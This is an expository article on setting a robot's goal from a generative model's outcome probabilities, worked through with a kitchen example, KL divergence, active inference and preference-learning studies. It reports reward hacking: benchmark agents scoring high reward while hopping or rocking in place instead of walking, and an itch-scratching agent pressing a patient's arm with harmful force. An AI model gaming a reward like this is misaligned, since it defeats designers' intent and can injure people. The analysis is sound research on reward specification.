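# Probable versus desirable outcomes: using a generative model's predictions as an AI system's goal

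## What it means to use a model's predictions as a goal

A generative model is a computer model that has learned a probability distribution over texts, images or videos and can draw new samples from it. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the examples in a large collection. Models of text and video usually work piece by piece. They estimate the next word or the next frame from everything before it, and the probability of the whole is the product of those estimates. For video, Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a sum of logarithms. With only three frames, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the sum is

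$$\ln P(\text{video}) = \ln P(f_1) + \ln P(f_2 \mid f_1) + \ln P(f_3 \mid f_1, f_2)$$

and every further frame adds one more term. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a corrupted picture. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and clean it up in many small steps.

A model of this kind can also assign probabilities to the ways a situation may turn out. Suppose a model trained on records of many homes predicts the state of a kitchen on the morning after dinner: clean with probability 0.30, dishes in the sink with probability 0.60, and something broken with probability 0.10 (figures invented for illustration). This list of possible outcomes and their probabilities is called an outcome distribution. The residents want the kitchen clean. They own a household robot that can work overnight, and somebody has to give it a goal.

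The figure of 0.60 is a statement about frequency. A model scores best in training when its probabilities agree with the proportions in its data, so if dishes stood in the sink on six recorded mornings out of ten, 0.60 is the right answer. Whether anybody was pleased to find them there plays no part in the score. (Developers often tune a model afterwards on instructions or human ratings, a stage known as post-training, and that can shift the probabilities.)

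The figures also depend on the description that goes in. Conditioning means restricting a distribution to the cases that carry a given label, word or result. In symbols, the probability of outcome $x$ given condition $c$ is

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x, c)}{p(c)}$$

that is, the share of the $c$ cases in which $x$ also occurs. The kitchen figures are conditional already, since they describe a kitchen, in the morning, with a dinner the night before. For a model that takes written prompts, the prompt is the condition, and different words would give different figures.

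### Stating a goal as a distribution

Engineers often state an agent's goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. In reinforcement learning, the agent then learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest total. Robot planners tend to use something simpler, a single goal state and a measure of the distance to it. Conkey and Hermans (2020), in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, object that a single goal state leaves out too much, because sensors are noisy, movements are imprecise, and the robot often has to estimate where its goal is. Planners commonly handle all of this with one tolerance, counting the goal as reached when the robot is close enough.

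Their alternative is to give the robot a probability distribution over end states. The older kinds of goal are special cases of this. A single goal state puts all the probability on one point, and a set of equally good states spreads it evenly over a region. A distribution can also have several peaks of different heights, which helps when several end states would do but some may be out of reach.

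One of their experiments shows the benefit. A simulated arm with seven joints had to move its hand into position to grasp a box, and the goal was a mixture of six clusters of hand positions around the box. Conkey and Hermans placed the box at 100 random spots on a table and drew 100 hand positions from the mixture each time. On average, about 40 of the 100 were out of the arm's reach, so a planner that picks one position must first check that the arm can reach it. Planning towards the whole mixture didn't need this check and brought the hand to a reachable cluster in 96.4% of runs.

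A target distribution, then, is an outcome distribution that an agent has the task of bringing about, and it stands in for the reward function. The agent also needs a measure of how far the world is from the target. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of outcome $x$ given how the agent behaves, and $\tau(x)$ for its probability under the target. Then

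$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{\tau(x)}$$

For each outcome, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of its actual probability $p$ to its target probability $\tau$, weights that by $p$, and adds up the results. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping $p$ and $\tau$ can change the result. In the order used here, the penalty is large when outcomes that are rare under the target happen often, and infinite when an outcome with zero target probability has any chance of happening.

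*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) uses this measure to build a general account of agents. It compares the actual distribution, part of which the agent can influence, with a target distribution. The agent reduces the divergence between them by acting, which moves the actual distribution towards the target, and by perceiving, which brings its beliefs into line with what it has observed. The target is therefore both the model with which the agent interprets its observations and a statement of what the agent should bring about. The paper discusses this under the heading "Models as Preferences" and credits the idea to active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who is a co-author. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

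Their framework also contains a translation between rewards and targets. A reward function $r(x)$ corresponds to the target

$$\tau(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Read in the other direction, $r(x)$ equals $\ln \tau(x)$ plus a constant. Anyone who adopts a target distribution has therefore adopted a reward as well, in which the worth of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability. (What the agent then does depends on whether it tries to match the whole distribution or only to produce outcomes that score highly under it.)

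This is not a problem when a designer chooses the probabilities with the goal in mind. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) train agents towards a target distribution over situations. They note that a roboticist could give dangerous situations low probability whatever the task, or learn the target from data about human preferences. The probabilities in such a target express value judgements. The formulas work equally well with a generative model's probabilities, which express frequency instead.

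Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, shows what the substitution assumes. Conkey and Hermans define a goal distribution as the probability of a state given that it satisfies the goal. Written out in full, this is

$$p(x \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{p(\text{goal} \mid x)\; p(x)}{p(\text{goal})}$$

The factor $p(\text{goal} \mid x)$ is the probability that outcome $x$ satisfies the goal, and $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ before considering the goal. Conkey and Hermans treat the goal distribution as proportional to $p(\text{goal} \mid x)$ alone, which assumes that all states are equally likely beforehand. A model trained on ordinary records supplies the other factor, $p(x)$. Using $p(x)$ alone as the target is correct only if every outcome is equally likely to satisfy the goal. That condition fails in a kitchen, where a clean counter is more likely to satisfy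 the residents than a broken dish. A designer who takes the target from a model must therefore be relying on the assumption that outcomes people were content with are already more common in the records.

### Why take the target from a generative model

One reason to use a model's predictions as a goal is that rewards are hard to write by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes the usual procedure as a loop in which designers propose a reward, train an agent on it, look at the agent's behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. The work is slow and error-prone even for experts. A reward given only for finishing the task may express the designer's intention well but give the agent almost nothing to learn from. Adding rewards for partial progress makes learning easier, but the agent may earn them in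 ways that nobody intended.

Language models now write and revise rewards too, and on benchmarks their rewards typically beat human-written ones by a wide margin. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports less encouraging results from a closer look at behaviour. Two of its authors watched recordings of the trained agents and rated how natural the movement looked. On tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two controllers that earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. In a simulation of care work, an agent tasked with scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons,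 enough to cause severe pain. Two raters make a small study, as the researchers acknowledge, but the hopping controller's score shows, without relying on ratings, that high reward on the walking task did not require walking.

Nobody writing a reward for scratching an itch thinks of every harmful way to do it, whereas a large collection of recordings of people scratching itches contains very few that end in injury. Records of ordinary life carry a great many such unstated requirements, and they exist in enormous quantities. Researchers have drawn on three kinds:

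- **Text.** *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) uses a language model to infer where a particular user would put household objects, from that user's earlier arrangements and the present state of the room.
- **Images.** Kapelyukh, Vosylius and Johns (2022), in *DALL-E-Bot*, have an image generator draw a natural arrangement of the objects on a table, and a robot then copies it.
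- **Video.** Escontrela and colleagues reward an agent for behaviour to which a model trained on videos of skilled performance gives high probability.

Kapelyukh and colleagues state the premise that pictures of scenes people have arranged implicitly contain human preferences about arrangement. The premise is reasonable for a dinner table, since people mostly set tables the way they like them. It is weaker for a kitchen the morning after a dinner, where the dishes are in the sink because everyone was tired. People made both scenes, and a model trained on pictures of both learns them in the same way.

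### What will happen, what people do, and what people want

Talk of a model's "predictions" easily runs together three questions, and the kitchen gives each a different answer.

*What will probably happen* in this kitchen tonight depends on the robot. If the robot is going to wash up, a clean kitchen is close to certain. *What people usually do* after dinner, according to the model's figures, is leave the dishes. *What people want*, in these residents' case, is a clean kitchen, and they would want it just as much if hardly any household on record had ever managed one.

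A generative model trained on records bears most directly on the question about habit. Its predictions are a forecast for this kitchen only if tonight goes the way such nights usually go, and a capable robot might change that. Hafner and colleagues argue more generally that an observer who can only watch may reasonably assume the future will follow the model, but that this assumption makes no sense for an agent that can influence the future, because the agent would have nothing to do if the future already matched the target. When the model's predictions become a target, "Dishes in the sink, 0.60" changes from an estimate that could turn out wrong into a state for the robot to produce.

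Futures studies, the field that helps governments and companies think about the long term, commonly distinguishes probable outcomes from wanted ones. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, reports that futurists commonly speak of possible, probable and preferable futures, and cites articles by Roy Amara from 1974 and 1981 as early examples. Probable futures are those people think likely to happen, usually because of current trends. Preferable futures are those people think ought to happen. Voros classes these as value judgements, whereas the other categories are mostly matters of knowledge. He adds a "projected" future, the continuation of business as usual, which one could also regard as the most probable of the probable futures.

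Voros notes that preferable futures can fall anywhere in this scheme, from the default that everyone expects to something most people would call preposterous. Knowing how probable a future is therefore does not settle whether anyone wants it. In the kitchen example, probability and desirability partly agree. The outcome that nobody wants, a breakage, is also the rarest, so a robot that avoided rare outcomes would at least avoid breaking dishes. But the most likely outcome is a full sink, with a clean kitchen a distant second, so a robot that pursued the most likely outcome would choose the full sink.

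A futurist who confuses the probable with the preferable writes a poor report that readers can disagree with, whereas a robot with the probable as its goal changes the kitchen itself. How much harm that does depends on when probable outcomes differ from wanted ones, and by how much once an agent starts pushing the world towards the probable. It also depends on whether a better prompt fixes this. The residents could ask the model for an *ideal* kitchen, or for mornings when somebody recorded that the cleaning had gone well, and the probabilities would change. It is uncertain whether the new probabilities would describe what the residents want or only what usually appears in the records under those words.

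## What an agent does when its target is the typical outcome

A robot that takes the kitchen figures as its target (clean 0.30, dishes in the sink 0.60, something broken 0.10) needs a rule for comparing those figures with what it can bring about. Two common rules lead to different behaviour from the same target. Under one, the robot tries to match the target's proportions across mornings. Under the other, it tries to produce only outcomes with a high probability under the target.

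Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, work out how the two rules relate. They call matching the "divergence objective" and likelihood maximising the "evidence objective".

### Two ways to pursue one target

With $p$ for the agent's actual outcomes and $\tau$ for the target, as before, matching means choosing the behaviour that makes $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tau)$ as small as possible. Likelihood maximising means choosing the behaviour that makes

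$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ln \tau(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln \tau(x)$$

as large as possible. This is the average log-probability, under the target, of the outcomes the agent produces.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the KL divergence splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_x p(x)\ln p(x) - \sum_x p(x)\ln \tau(x) = -H(p) - \mathbb{E}_p[\ln \tau(x)]$$

Here $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$ is the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}_p[\ln \tau(x)] + H(p)$, so matching adds a bonus for unpredictability to the expected log-likelihood that a likelihood maximiser pursues.

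Millidge and colleagues illustrate the difference between matching a target distribution and maximising likelihood under it, using a target with two peaks, centred on 1 and 4. The agent could adjust its own two-peaked distribution. Under matching, that distribution came to fit the target almost exactly. Under likelihood maximising, it collapsed into a very sharp spike at the target's highest point. The two rules lead to nearly the same behaviour when the target puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, because matching then also means producing that outcome nearly every time.

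The bonus for varied observations is useful because agents often can't see everything that matters, and it then becomes a preference for informative observations. Millidge and colleagues show this by splitting the divergence another way, into a term for how far the observations are from the target and a term for how much the agent expects to learn about hidden facts. The second term leads a matching agent to explore. They also find that most objectives in reinforcement learning derive from likelihood maximising. Some of those methods add a bonus for random actions, but random actions explore a large world poorly and don't guarantee varied outcomes. So a designer who uses log-probabilities as rewards in a standard learning algorithm should expect something close to likelihood maximising.

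### The kitchen with full control

Suppose the robot can control how often each outcome occurs. A matching robot can then reduce the KL divergence to zero by copying the target distribution exactly. It leaves the kitchen clean on 30% of mornings, leaves the dishes on 60%, and breaks something on 10%, or about 36 mornings a year. It could avoid all of these breakages, but it causes them because a year without any would be atypical.

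A robot that maximises likelihood scores $\ln 0.30 = -1.20$ for a clean morning, $\ln 0.60 = -0.51$ for a morning with dishes and $\ln 0.10 = -2.30$ for a breakage. Its average score is highest when every morning has dishes, so it never cleans or breaks anything.

Neither robot gives the residents the kitchen they want, and a robot that did would score badly under both rules. Cleaning every night puts the robot at a divergence of $\ln(1/0.30) = 1.20$ nats from the target (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Leaving the dishes every night puts it less than half as far away, at $\ln(1/0.60) = 0.51$ nats.

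People often behave like the matching robot, a habit psychologists call probability matching. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two options, one rewarded 90% of the time and the other 10%. The best strategy is always to choose the 90% option, but many people choose the other about 10% of the time, which lowers their expected success rate from 90% to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$. Millidge and colleagues point out that an agent minimising a divergence produces exactly this pattern if its target gives each option a probability equal to its chance of reward. They suggest that the habit isn't simply irrational, because when the odds can change without notice, someone who keeps trying the poorer option will find out sooner. Their argument is mathematical, and they call for experiments to test whether people really follow either rule.

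The defence doesn't apply to the kitchen robot, even if it holds for a laboratory task. A participant who occasionally tries the poor option loses a small payoff and may learn something, but the robot learns nothing useful from breaking its thirtieth plate.

### Between the two rules

A designer can also choose a point between matching and likelihood maximising by giving the entropy bonus a weight $\beta$. Escontrela and colleagues do something like this in their video method, where the agent's reward is the log-probability of the next frame plus $\beta$ times a bonus for exploring. If the bonus were exactly the entropy and the agent had full control, the best it could do would be

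$$p(x) \propto \tau(x)^{1/\beta}$$

where the sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Setting $\beta = 1$ gives matching. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the behaviour approaches likelihood maximising.

In the kitchen, $\beta = 0.2$ means raising each target probability to the fifth power and rescaling so that they add up to one. The kitchen is then clean on 3.0% of mornings, has dishes on 97.0%, and has something broken on roughly one morning in 8,000. This nearly eliminates breakages, but it also makes clean mornings rare. Raising $\beta$ above 1 pushes the three outcomes towards equal shares, which means more breakages than in the records. No setting of $\beta$ produces a clean kitchen on more than about 34% of mornings. The weight controls how closely the robot reproduces the spread of outcomes in the records, and no setting makes a clean kitchen the most common outcome, because it isn't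 the most common one in the records.

### Why the most probable sequence is not a typical one

A robot whose target is the typical outcome may fill the sink every morning, even though no household's records look like that. It is pursuing the most probable single sequence, which can differ from a typical one. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weighted coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. In 1,000 flips, a typical sequence has roughly 600 heads and 400 tails. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads in a row, which nobody will ever see.

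If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the chance of 1,000 heads in 1,000 flips is $0.6^{1000}$, or about $10^{-222}$. Any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has a chance of about $10^{-292}$, smaller by a factor of $10^{70}$. But there are about $5 \times 10^{290}$ sequences with 600 heads and only one with 1,000, so exactly 600 heads comes up about 2.6% of the time. About 95% of all runs have between 570 and 630 heads.

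Under the model, the probability that the kitchen sink is full of dishes on a given morning is also 0.60. If the mornings are independent, the most probable sequence of 1,000 mornings is a full sink every time, and a robot that maximises likelihood would produce that sequence.

The same effect occurs with images. Escontrela and colleagues cite models trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. These models often give the highest probability to an image of plain background, although the collection contains no blank images. The reason is probably similar to that for the coin. Most pixels are background in most of the pictures, so an all-background image has the most likely value at nearly every pixel, just as a row of heads has the more likely result at every flip.

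Escontrela and colleagues conclude that an agent should match the distribution of the videos, which is why their reward includes the exploration bonus. This correction is sound for them because their videos show skilled performance, so a typical video shows something worth doing. In the kitchen, the same correction would stop the agent from exaggerating whatever is most common in the records, as maximising likelihood does. But the agent would also reproduce the breakages along with the clean mornings, each at its recorded rate.

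### A choice between two imperfect policies

Few robots can produce whatever mix of outcomes they like. More often, an agent has a handful of policies, or rules for choosing actions, each with its own chances of success and failure. Suppose the kitchen robot must choose between policy A, under which it washes up carefully, and policy B, under which it is clumsy and mostly leaves things alone.

| | Clean | Dishes | Broken | Average log-probability | Entropy | KL from target |
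|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | −1.13 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Policy B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.01 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

The residents would choose A without hesitation. It cleans the kitchen on nine mornings out of ten and never breaks anything. A matching robot compares the divergences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, \tau) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 0.99 - 0.18 = 0.81$$

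$$\mathrm{KL}(B \,\|\, \tau) = 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx -0.08 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.06$$

It picks B by a wide margin, even though B breaks things twice as often as the households in the records did. A likelihood-maximising robot also picks B, by −1.01 to −1.13.

The second result is more surprising, because B causes more breakages, and a breakage is the least probable outcome. Relative to a morning of dishes, the robot's penalty is $\ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$ for a clean morning and $\ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79$ for a breakage. It therefore treats a breakage as only about 2.6 times as bad as a clean kitchen, which the residents don't consider bad at all. Policy A has an average penalty of $0.9 \times 0.69 = 0.62$ because it produces many clean mornings. B produces a few clean mornings and a few breakages, for a lower average penalty of $0.2 \times 0.69 + 0.2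 \times 1.79 = 0.50$. So the rarity of breakages leads the robot to choose the safer policy only if that policy doesn't also produce too many clean mornings.

Matching the target puts A at a further disadvantage, mostly because A is reliable. Its divergence from the target is 0.75 higher than the other policy's, with 0.13 of that gap coming from the log-probabilities and 0.63 from the entropies (the parts are rounded).

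### The same calculation with the distributions swapped

Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, p) = \sum_x \tau(x)\,\ln\frac{\tau(x)}{p(x)}$$

This version weights outcomes by their probability under the target, so the penalty is large when something common under the target is rare in the agent's behaviour. Training a generative model on data amounts to minimising a divergence in this order, with the data in place of $\tau$ and the model in place of $p$. The order makes sense there because a forecaster who rules out something that then happens has made a serious mistake.

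This version of the rule is a perverse goal for a robot. Policy B scores 0.05. Policy A never breaks anything, so its sum contains the term $0.1\ln(0.1/0)$, which is infinite, and A gets the worst possible score because of the quality that makes it attractive. If a designer altered A so that it broke something on one morning in a thousand, in place of a clean morning, its score would fall from infinity to 1.21. A robot that followed this rule would therefore have a reason to cause occasional accidents deliberately.

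The direction of the divergence changes how heavily the robot penalises policy A, but not which policy it picks. It picks B in all three calculations, so the problem lies in the target.

### Active inference

Friston's active inference is the most developed theory of agents that act to fulfil their own predictions. It grew out of an account of living things. An animal must keep its temperature, blood sugar and so on within narrow limits, so it spends its life in a small set of characteristic states. In the theory's terms, the animal avoids surprise, where the surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\ln P(o)$, which grows as the observation becomes less probable.

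In this theory, preferences are prior expectations. A creature that needs food expects to be fed and acts to make that happen. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) treats a reward as a sensory state that the agent aims to visit frequently, whereas reinforcement learning treats it as a signal from the environment.

To choose a plan $\pi$, the agent looks for a low value of a quantity called expected free energy. Its core is

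$$G(\pi) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,P^*(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(p(o \mid s))\big]$$

In the first term, $q(s \mid \pi)$ is the agent's forecast of the states $s$ that the plan will lead to, and $P^*(s)$ is its preference distribution. Minimising this term, called risk, is the same as matching. The other term, ambiguity, is high when the plan leads to states that are hard to infer from observations. If the agent is still learning how its world works, further terms favour plans from which it would learn more.

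Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, draw the same distinction as Millidge and colleagues. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, whereas an agent that aims to match a distribution divides its time among states in proportion to their prior probability. In practice, active inference falls between the two rules, and Millidge and colleagues find that its objective, expected free energy, matches neither exactly. They expect it to become pure likelihood maximising once an agent has fully learned a deterministic world and has no more information to gain.

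### The dark-room objection

Critics of this theory have long objected that a creature that acts to keep its predictions accurate could go somewhere with nothing to predict. The Brains Blog's *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) pictures such a creature drawn to quiet corners where its predictions "of darkness and silence and lack of food" come true, but real animals don't live like that. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the puzzle in 2012, writing it as a conversation in which they played an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Sun and Firestone revived it in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), charging that an agent can "hack" the aim of reducing prediction error by moving to a place where nothing happens.

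Friston's answer depends on what "surprise" means. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the long-run surprise of a creature's states taken by themselves, $H(S)$, from their surprise given the creature's own model, $H(S \mid m)$. A dark room makes $H(S)$ low, but the theory concerns $H(S \mid m)$, and the model $m$ contains beliefs about what sort of life the creature leads. Some of these beliefs are innate, such as the aversion to dehydration produced by natural selection, and others come from experience. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.001 to a day without food and 0.5 to a day with some ordinary disturbance. The day without food then has a surprise of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats, and the day with a disturbance has a surprise of only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ nats. Staying in a dark room without food would therefore be very surprising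 for this animal, even though little happens there. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a dark room would not surprise every creature, since a bat might well expect to spend a long time in one.

Others answer that curiosity would get the creature out of the dark room. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent reducing its prediction error over the long term will explore. Sun and Firestone had anticipated a reply like this. People dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and read poetry, and it is hard to see all of that as gathering information that will be useful later.

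*Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, develops the first answer by defining a goal as a prediction with high precision, which means the agent holds on to it firmly when the evidence disagrees. Some bodily predictions are precise from birth. Others become precise when a person repeats an action until it is a habit, or adopts the expectations of parents and peers. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, summarise the idea as a bias towards optimism, in which an agent predicts a full belly, finds itself hungry, and removes the error by eating. Klein, in another reply to Sun and Firestone's original article, argues that a theory that can be made to fit every behaviour must still explain how motivation works in a brain with limited space, speed and energy.

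The debate is about brains, and much of it is about whether one principle can explain all of mental life. For an engineer the question is narrower: does a preference distribution that somebody specifies separately keep an agent out of the dark room? It does. In the kitchen, the residents could write down a preference distribution of their own, say clean 0.98, dishes 0.019 and broken 0.001. Measured against that, policy A has a divergence of 0.09 and policy B one of 2.81. Likelihood maximising prefers A too, by −0.41 to −3.76. (Matching with full control would still break something on one morning in a thousand, so even here a designer must remember that the robot will treat small probabilities as quotas.)

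The remedy works because the robot no longer uses its forecast to evaluate outcomes. It uses its model of the world to predict what each policy is likely to lead to, and the residents' figures to choose which results to aim for. In that sense, anyone who gives the standard answer to the dark-room objection accepts the critics' main point, that accurate prediction alone gives an agent no reason to leave the room. Somebody or something has to build that reason into $P^*$.

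Natural selection filtered animals' expectations by their consequences, since animals that expected to go without food and lived accordingly left few descendants. Training selects a generative model's probabilities only for how well they match the frequencies in its data.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, report that the literature has given hardly any attention to how designers should specify $P^*$. They say designers generally have to write it in advance, because these agents mostly can't learn what they should do. In their own experiment, on a grid of nine squares, they compared a "hard" preference, which put nearly all the probability on one square, with a "soft" one that spread it over several. When agents had a separate preference for each step along the way, all ten hard-preference agents reached the goal in every episode from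 the eighth onwards, while the soft-preference agents continued to miss it occasionally. When agents had a preference only for the final goal, both kinds made more mistakes, and the soft-preference agents did very slightly better.

### Preferences learned from experience

Instead of writing $P^*$ by hand, designers can let the agent learn it from what happens. Sajid and colleagues tried this in a small simulation. Their agent moves around a frozen lake of nine squares. One square holds a Frisbee and another is a hole, and an agent that enters either one stays there for the rest of the episode.

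The researchers gave the agent preferences by making its expectation of reaching the Frisbee about 3,000 times stronger than its expectation of falling in the hole. It scored 99.9 out of 100 on average, while a version with no preferences scored 50. That version ended up in the hole as often as with the Frisbee, which was sensible from its point of view because finding either one reveals where the other is.

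The researchers then removed the preferences and let the agent form its own. The agent keeps a count for each kind of outcome. All the counts start equal, and each experience adds to one of them. The larger an outcome's share of the total, the more the agent prefers it. In some runs the agent found the hole first. Because it could not get out, it repeatedly observed itself in the hole, the count rose, and it learned to prefer holes. In other runs the same thing happened with the Frisbee. Sajid and colleagues call the results hole-seeking and Frisbee-seeking agents. In another version the agent learned both the layout of the lake and its own preferences. It explored at first, and after five trials it went straight to the hole.

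The hole-seeking agent is successful by the standards of active inference. Sajid and colleagues count an agent as successful if it settles into a consistent way of life and keeps to it, which this agent does. They acknowledge that an observer or the game's designer may disagree, and that an agent's ulterior motives are clearly undesirable when it is meant to solve a task somebody has set.

An agent that learns $P^*$ from experience loses the contrast that made $P^*$ useful. Torresan and colleagues describe the risk term as the gap between how things are and how they should be for the agent. When both sides of that comparison come from the same record of events, the gap closes, and the agent has no standard left by which to judge the usual course of events to be bad. Suppose the kitchen robot starts with a count of one for each outcome and then watches 1,000 ordinary mornings, 300 of them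 clean, 600 with dishes and 100 with something broken. Its learned preferences are 0.300, 0.599 and 0.101, which match the original forecast to within rounding. The 98% preference for a clean kitchen was information about the residents that the robot could not have learned by counting outcomes.

The lake is an extreme case, however, and we can't assume that a generative model would fare the same way. The agent began with no preferences, so the experience it learned from reflected only where it happened to go. The people in a household's records did have preferences, and their actions partly reflect what they wanted. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) use this connection in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, where an active inference agent learns its preference distribution from an expert's demonstrations. They report results comparable with those of established methods for inferring rewards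 from behaviour. The agent still copies what usually happens in its data, but the data come from somebody who was already trying to reach the goal.

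## When typical outcomes are a good guide to wanted ones

The argument for using a generative model's predictions as a goal is that people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so records of those surroundings reflect their preferences. Several experiments support it.

### Preferences in the state of the world

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) make this argument precise in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They write that when a robot starts work in a place where people have been acting, the state of that place is "already optimized for what humans want". Suppose Alice sends her robot to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Relatively few ways of moving around the room would have spared the vase, so the robot can conclude that she cares about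 it.

Their algorithm turns this into a calculation. The robot observes a single state $s_0$ and considers many possible reward functions, each with its own parameters $\theta$. For each one it works out how probable $s_0$ would be if Alice had been acting on that reward:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_h p(h \mid \theta)$$

The sum runs over every history $h$ of Alice's actions that ends in $s_0$. The robot then adopts the $\theta$ that maximizes this probability. The calculation assumes that Alice chooses almost at random between options of similar value and nearly always takes the best option when it is much better than the others.

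Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. In one, a basket near some apple trees held two apples, and the robot had no instructions. It inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and kept picking them. In another, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running and delivered the second battery. Methods that only penalise changes to the surroundings failed at the apple task and at the harder version of the battery task.

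The inference depends on what Alice could have done as well as on what she did. Two apples in her basket after a few steps suggest that she was keen to pick them, but two apples after 100 steps suggest that she hardly cared, since she could have picked many more.

The kitchen figures (clean 0.30, dishes 0.60, broken 0.10) look different in this light. Leave breakages aside and suppose that on each evening the residents either wash up or leave the dishes. Let $v$ be the value to them of a clean kitchen and $c$ the effort of washing up. (The reward functions in the grid worlds contain no cost of effort, so $c$ is an addition here.) Under the same model of noisy choice,

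$$\frac{P(\text{clean})}{P(\text{dishes})} = e^{\,v-c} = \frac{0.30}{0.60}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v - c = -0.69$$

If a tired resident values the effort of washing up at −2 units, a clean kitchen is worth 1.31 units, since the two add up to −0.69. A robot that does the washing up spares the residents the effort, so it should clean every night. A robot that uses log-probability as its reward works with the same −0.69 but doesn't add back the 2 units of effort, so it leaves the dishes.

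So the records do contain evidence that the residents want a clean kitchen, but extracting it requires an estimate of $c$, the effort of washing up, which can't be worked out from the frequencies alone. If washing up took no effort, the same frequencies would mean that the residents slightly preferred a full sink.

Plain frequency, however, can reveal preferences that people didn't have to act on. In one of the grid worlds, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. The algorithm therefore gave broken vases almost no weight, and the robot walked through the vase. Shah and colleagues give a larger example. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so a method that looks for the results of human effort will miss the preference. A generative model trained on pictures of thousands of rooms should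 handle the vase better, because intact vases are far more common than broken ones whether or not anyone had to walk around them.

The grid-world experiments also relied on strong assumptions. The researchers gave the robot a model of how its world worked and told it which features to consider, such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of this prior knowledge with learned components and reproduced skills in a physics simulator, each from a single observed state. That state came from an agent already performing the skill optimally, which makes it a much better source of information than an average room.

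### Copying a typical table

DALL-E-Bot, the table-arranging robot of Kapelyukh and colleagues, makes no inference about anyone's motives. It copies a generated picture, in five steps:

1. A camera on the robot's wrist photographs the table from above, and a detection program outlines each object. A captioning program then describes the objects one by one.
2. The robot keeps only the nouns and joins them into a prompt, such as "A fork, a knife, a plate, and a spoon, top-down".
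3. DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, produces a batch of pictures. If something on the table has to stay put, the robot fixes that part of the picture in advance.
4. The robot discards pictures with the wrong number of objects or with movable objects that overlap. It pairs the objects in each remaining picture with the real ones by visual similarity, and keeps the picture with the best overall match.
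5. It works out how far to move and turn each real object to match the picture, and a suction gripper does the rest.

The prompt doesn't describe the table with words of praise such as "neat" or "good", so the results are a fair test of whether people like the typical arrangement itself.

Kapelyukh and colleagues showed 40 people photographs of the finished tables and asked how happy they would be, from 1 to 10, if a robot had done this in their home. The participants were of 18 nationalities and ranged in age from 22 to 71. Each rated five methods on three kinds of scene, with five starting layouts for each, giving 3,000 ratings in total.

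| Method | Dining | Office | Fruit | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions without overlap | 2.03 | 3.56 | 2.94 | 2.84 |
| Objects in a straight line | 4.08 | 3.36 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| First generated picture, no filtering | 3.87 | 6.54 | 7.45 | 5.95 |
| A new picture after each object | 4.88 | 7.37 | 9.59 | 7.28 |
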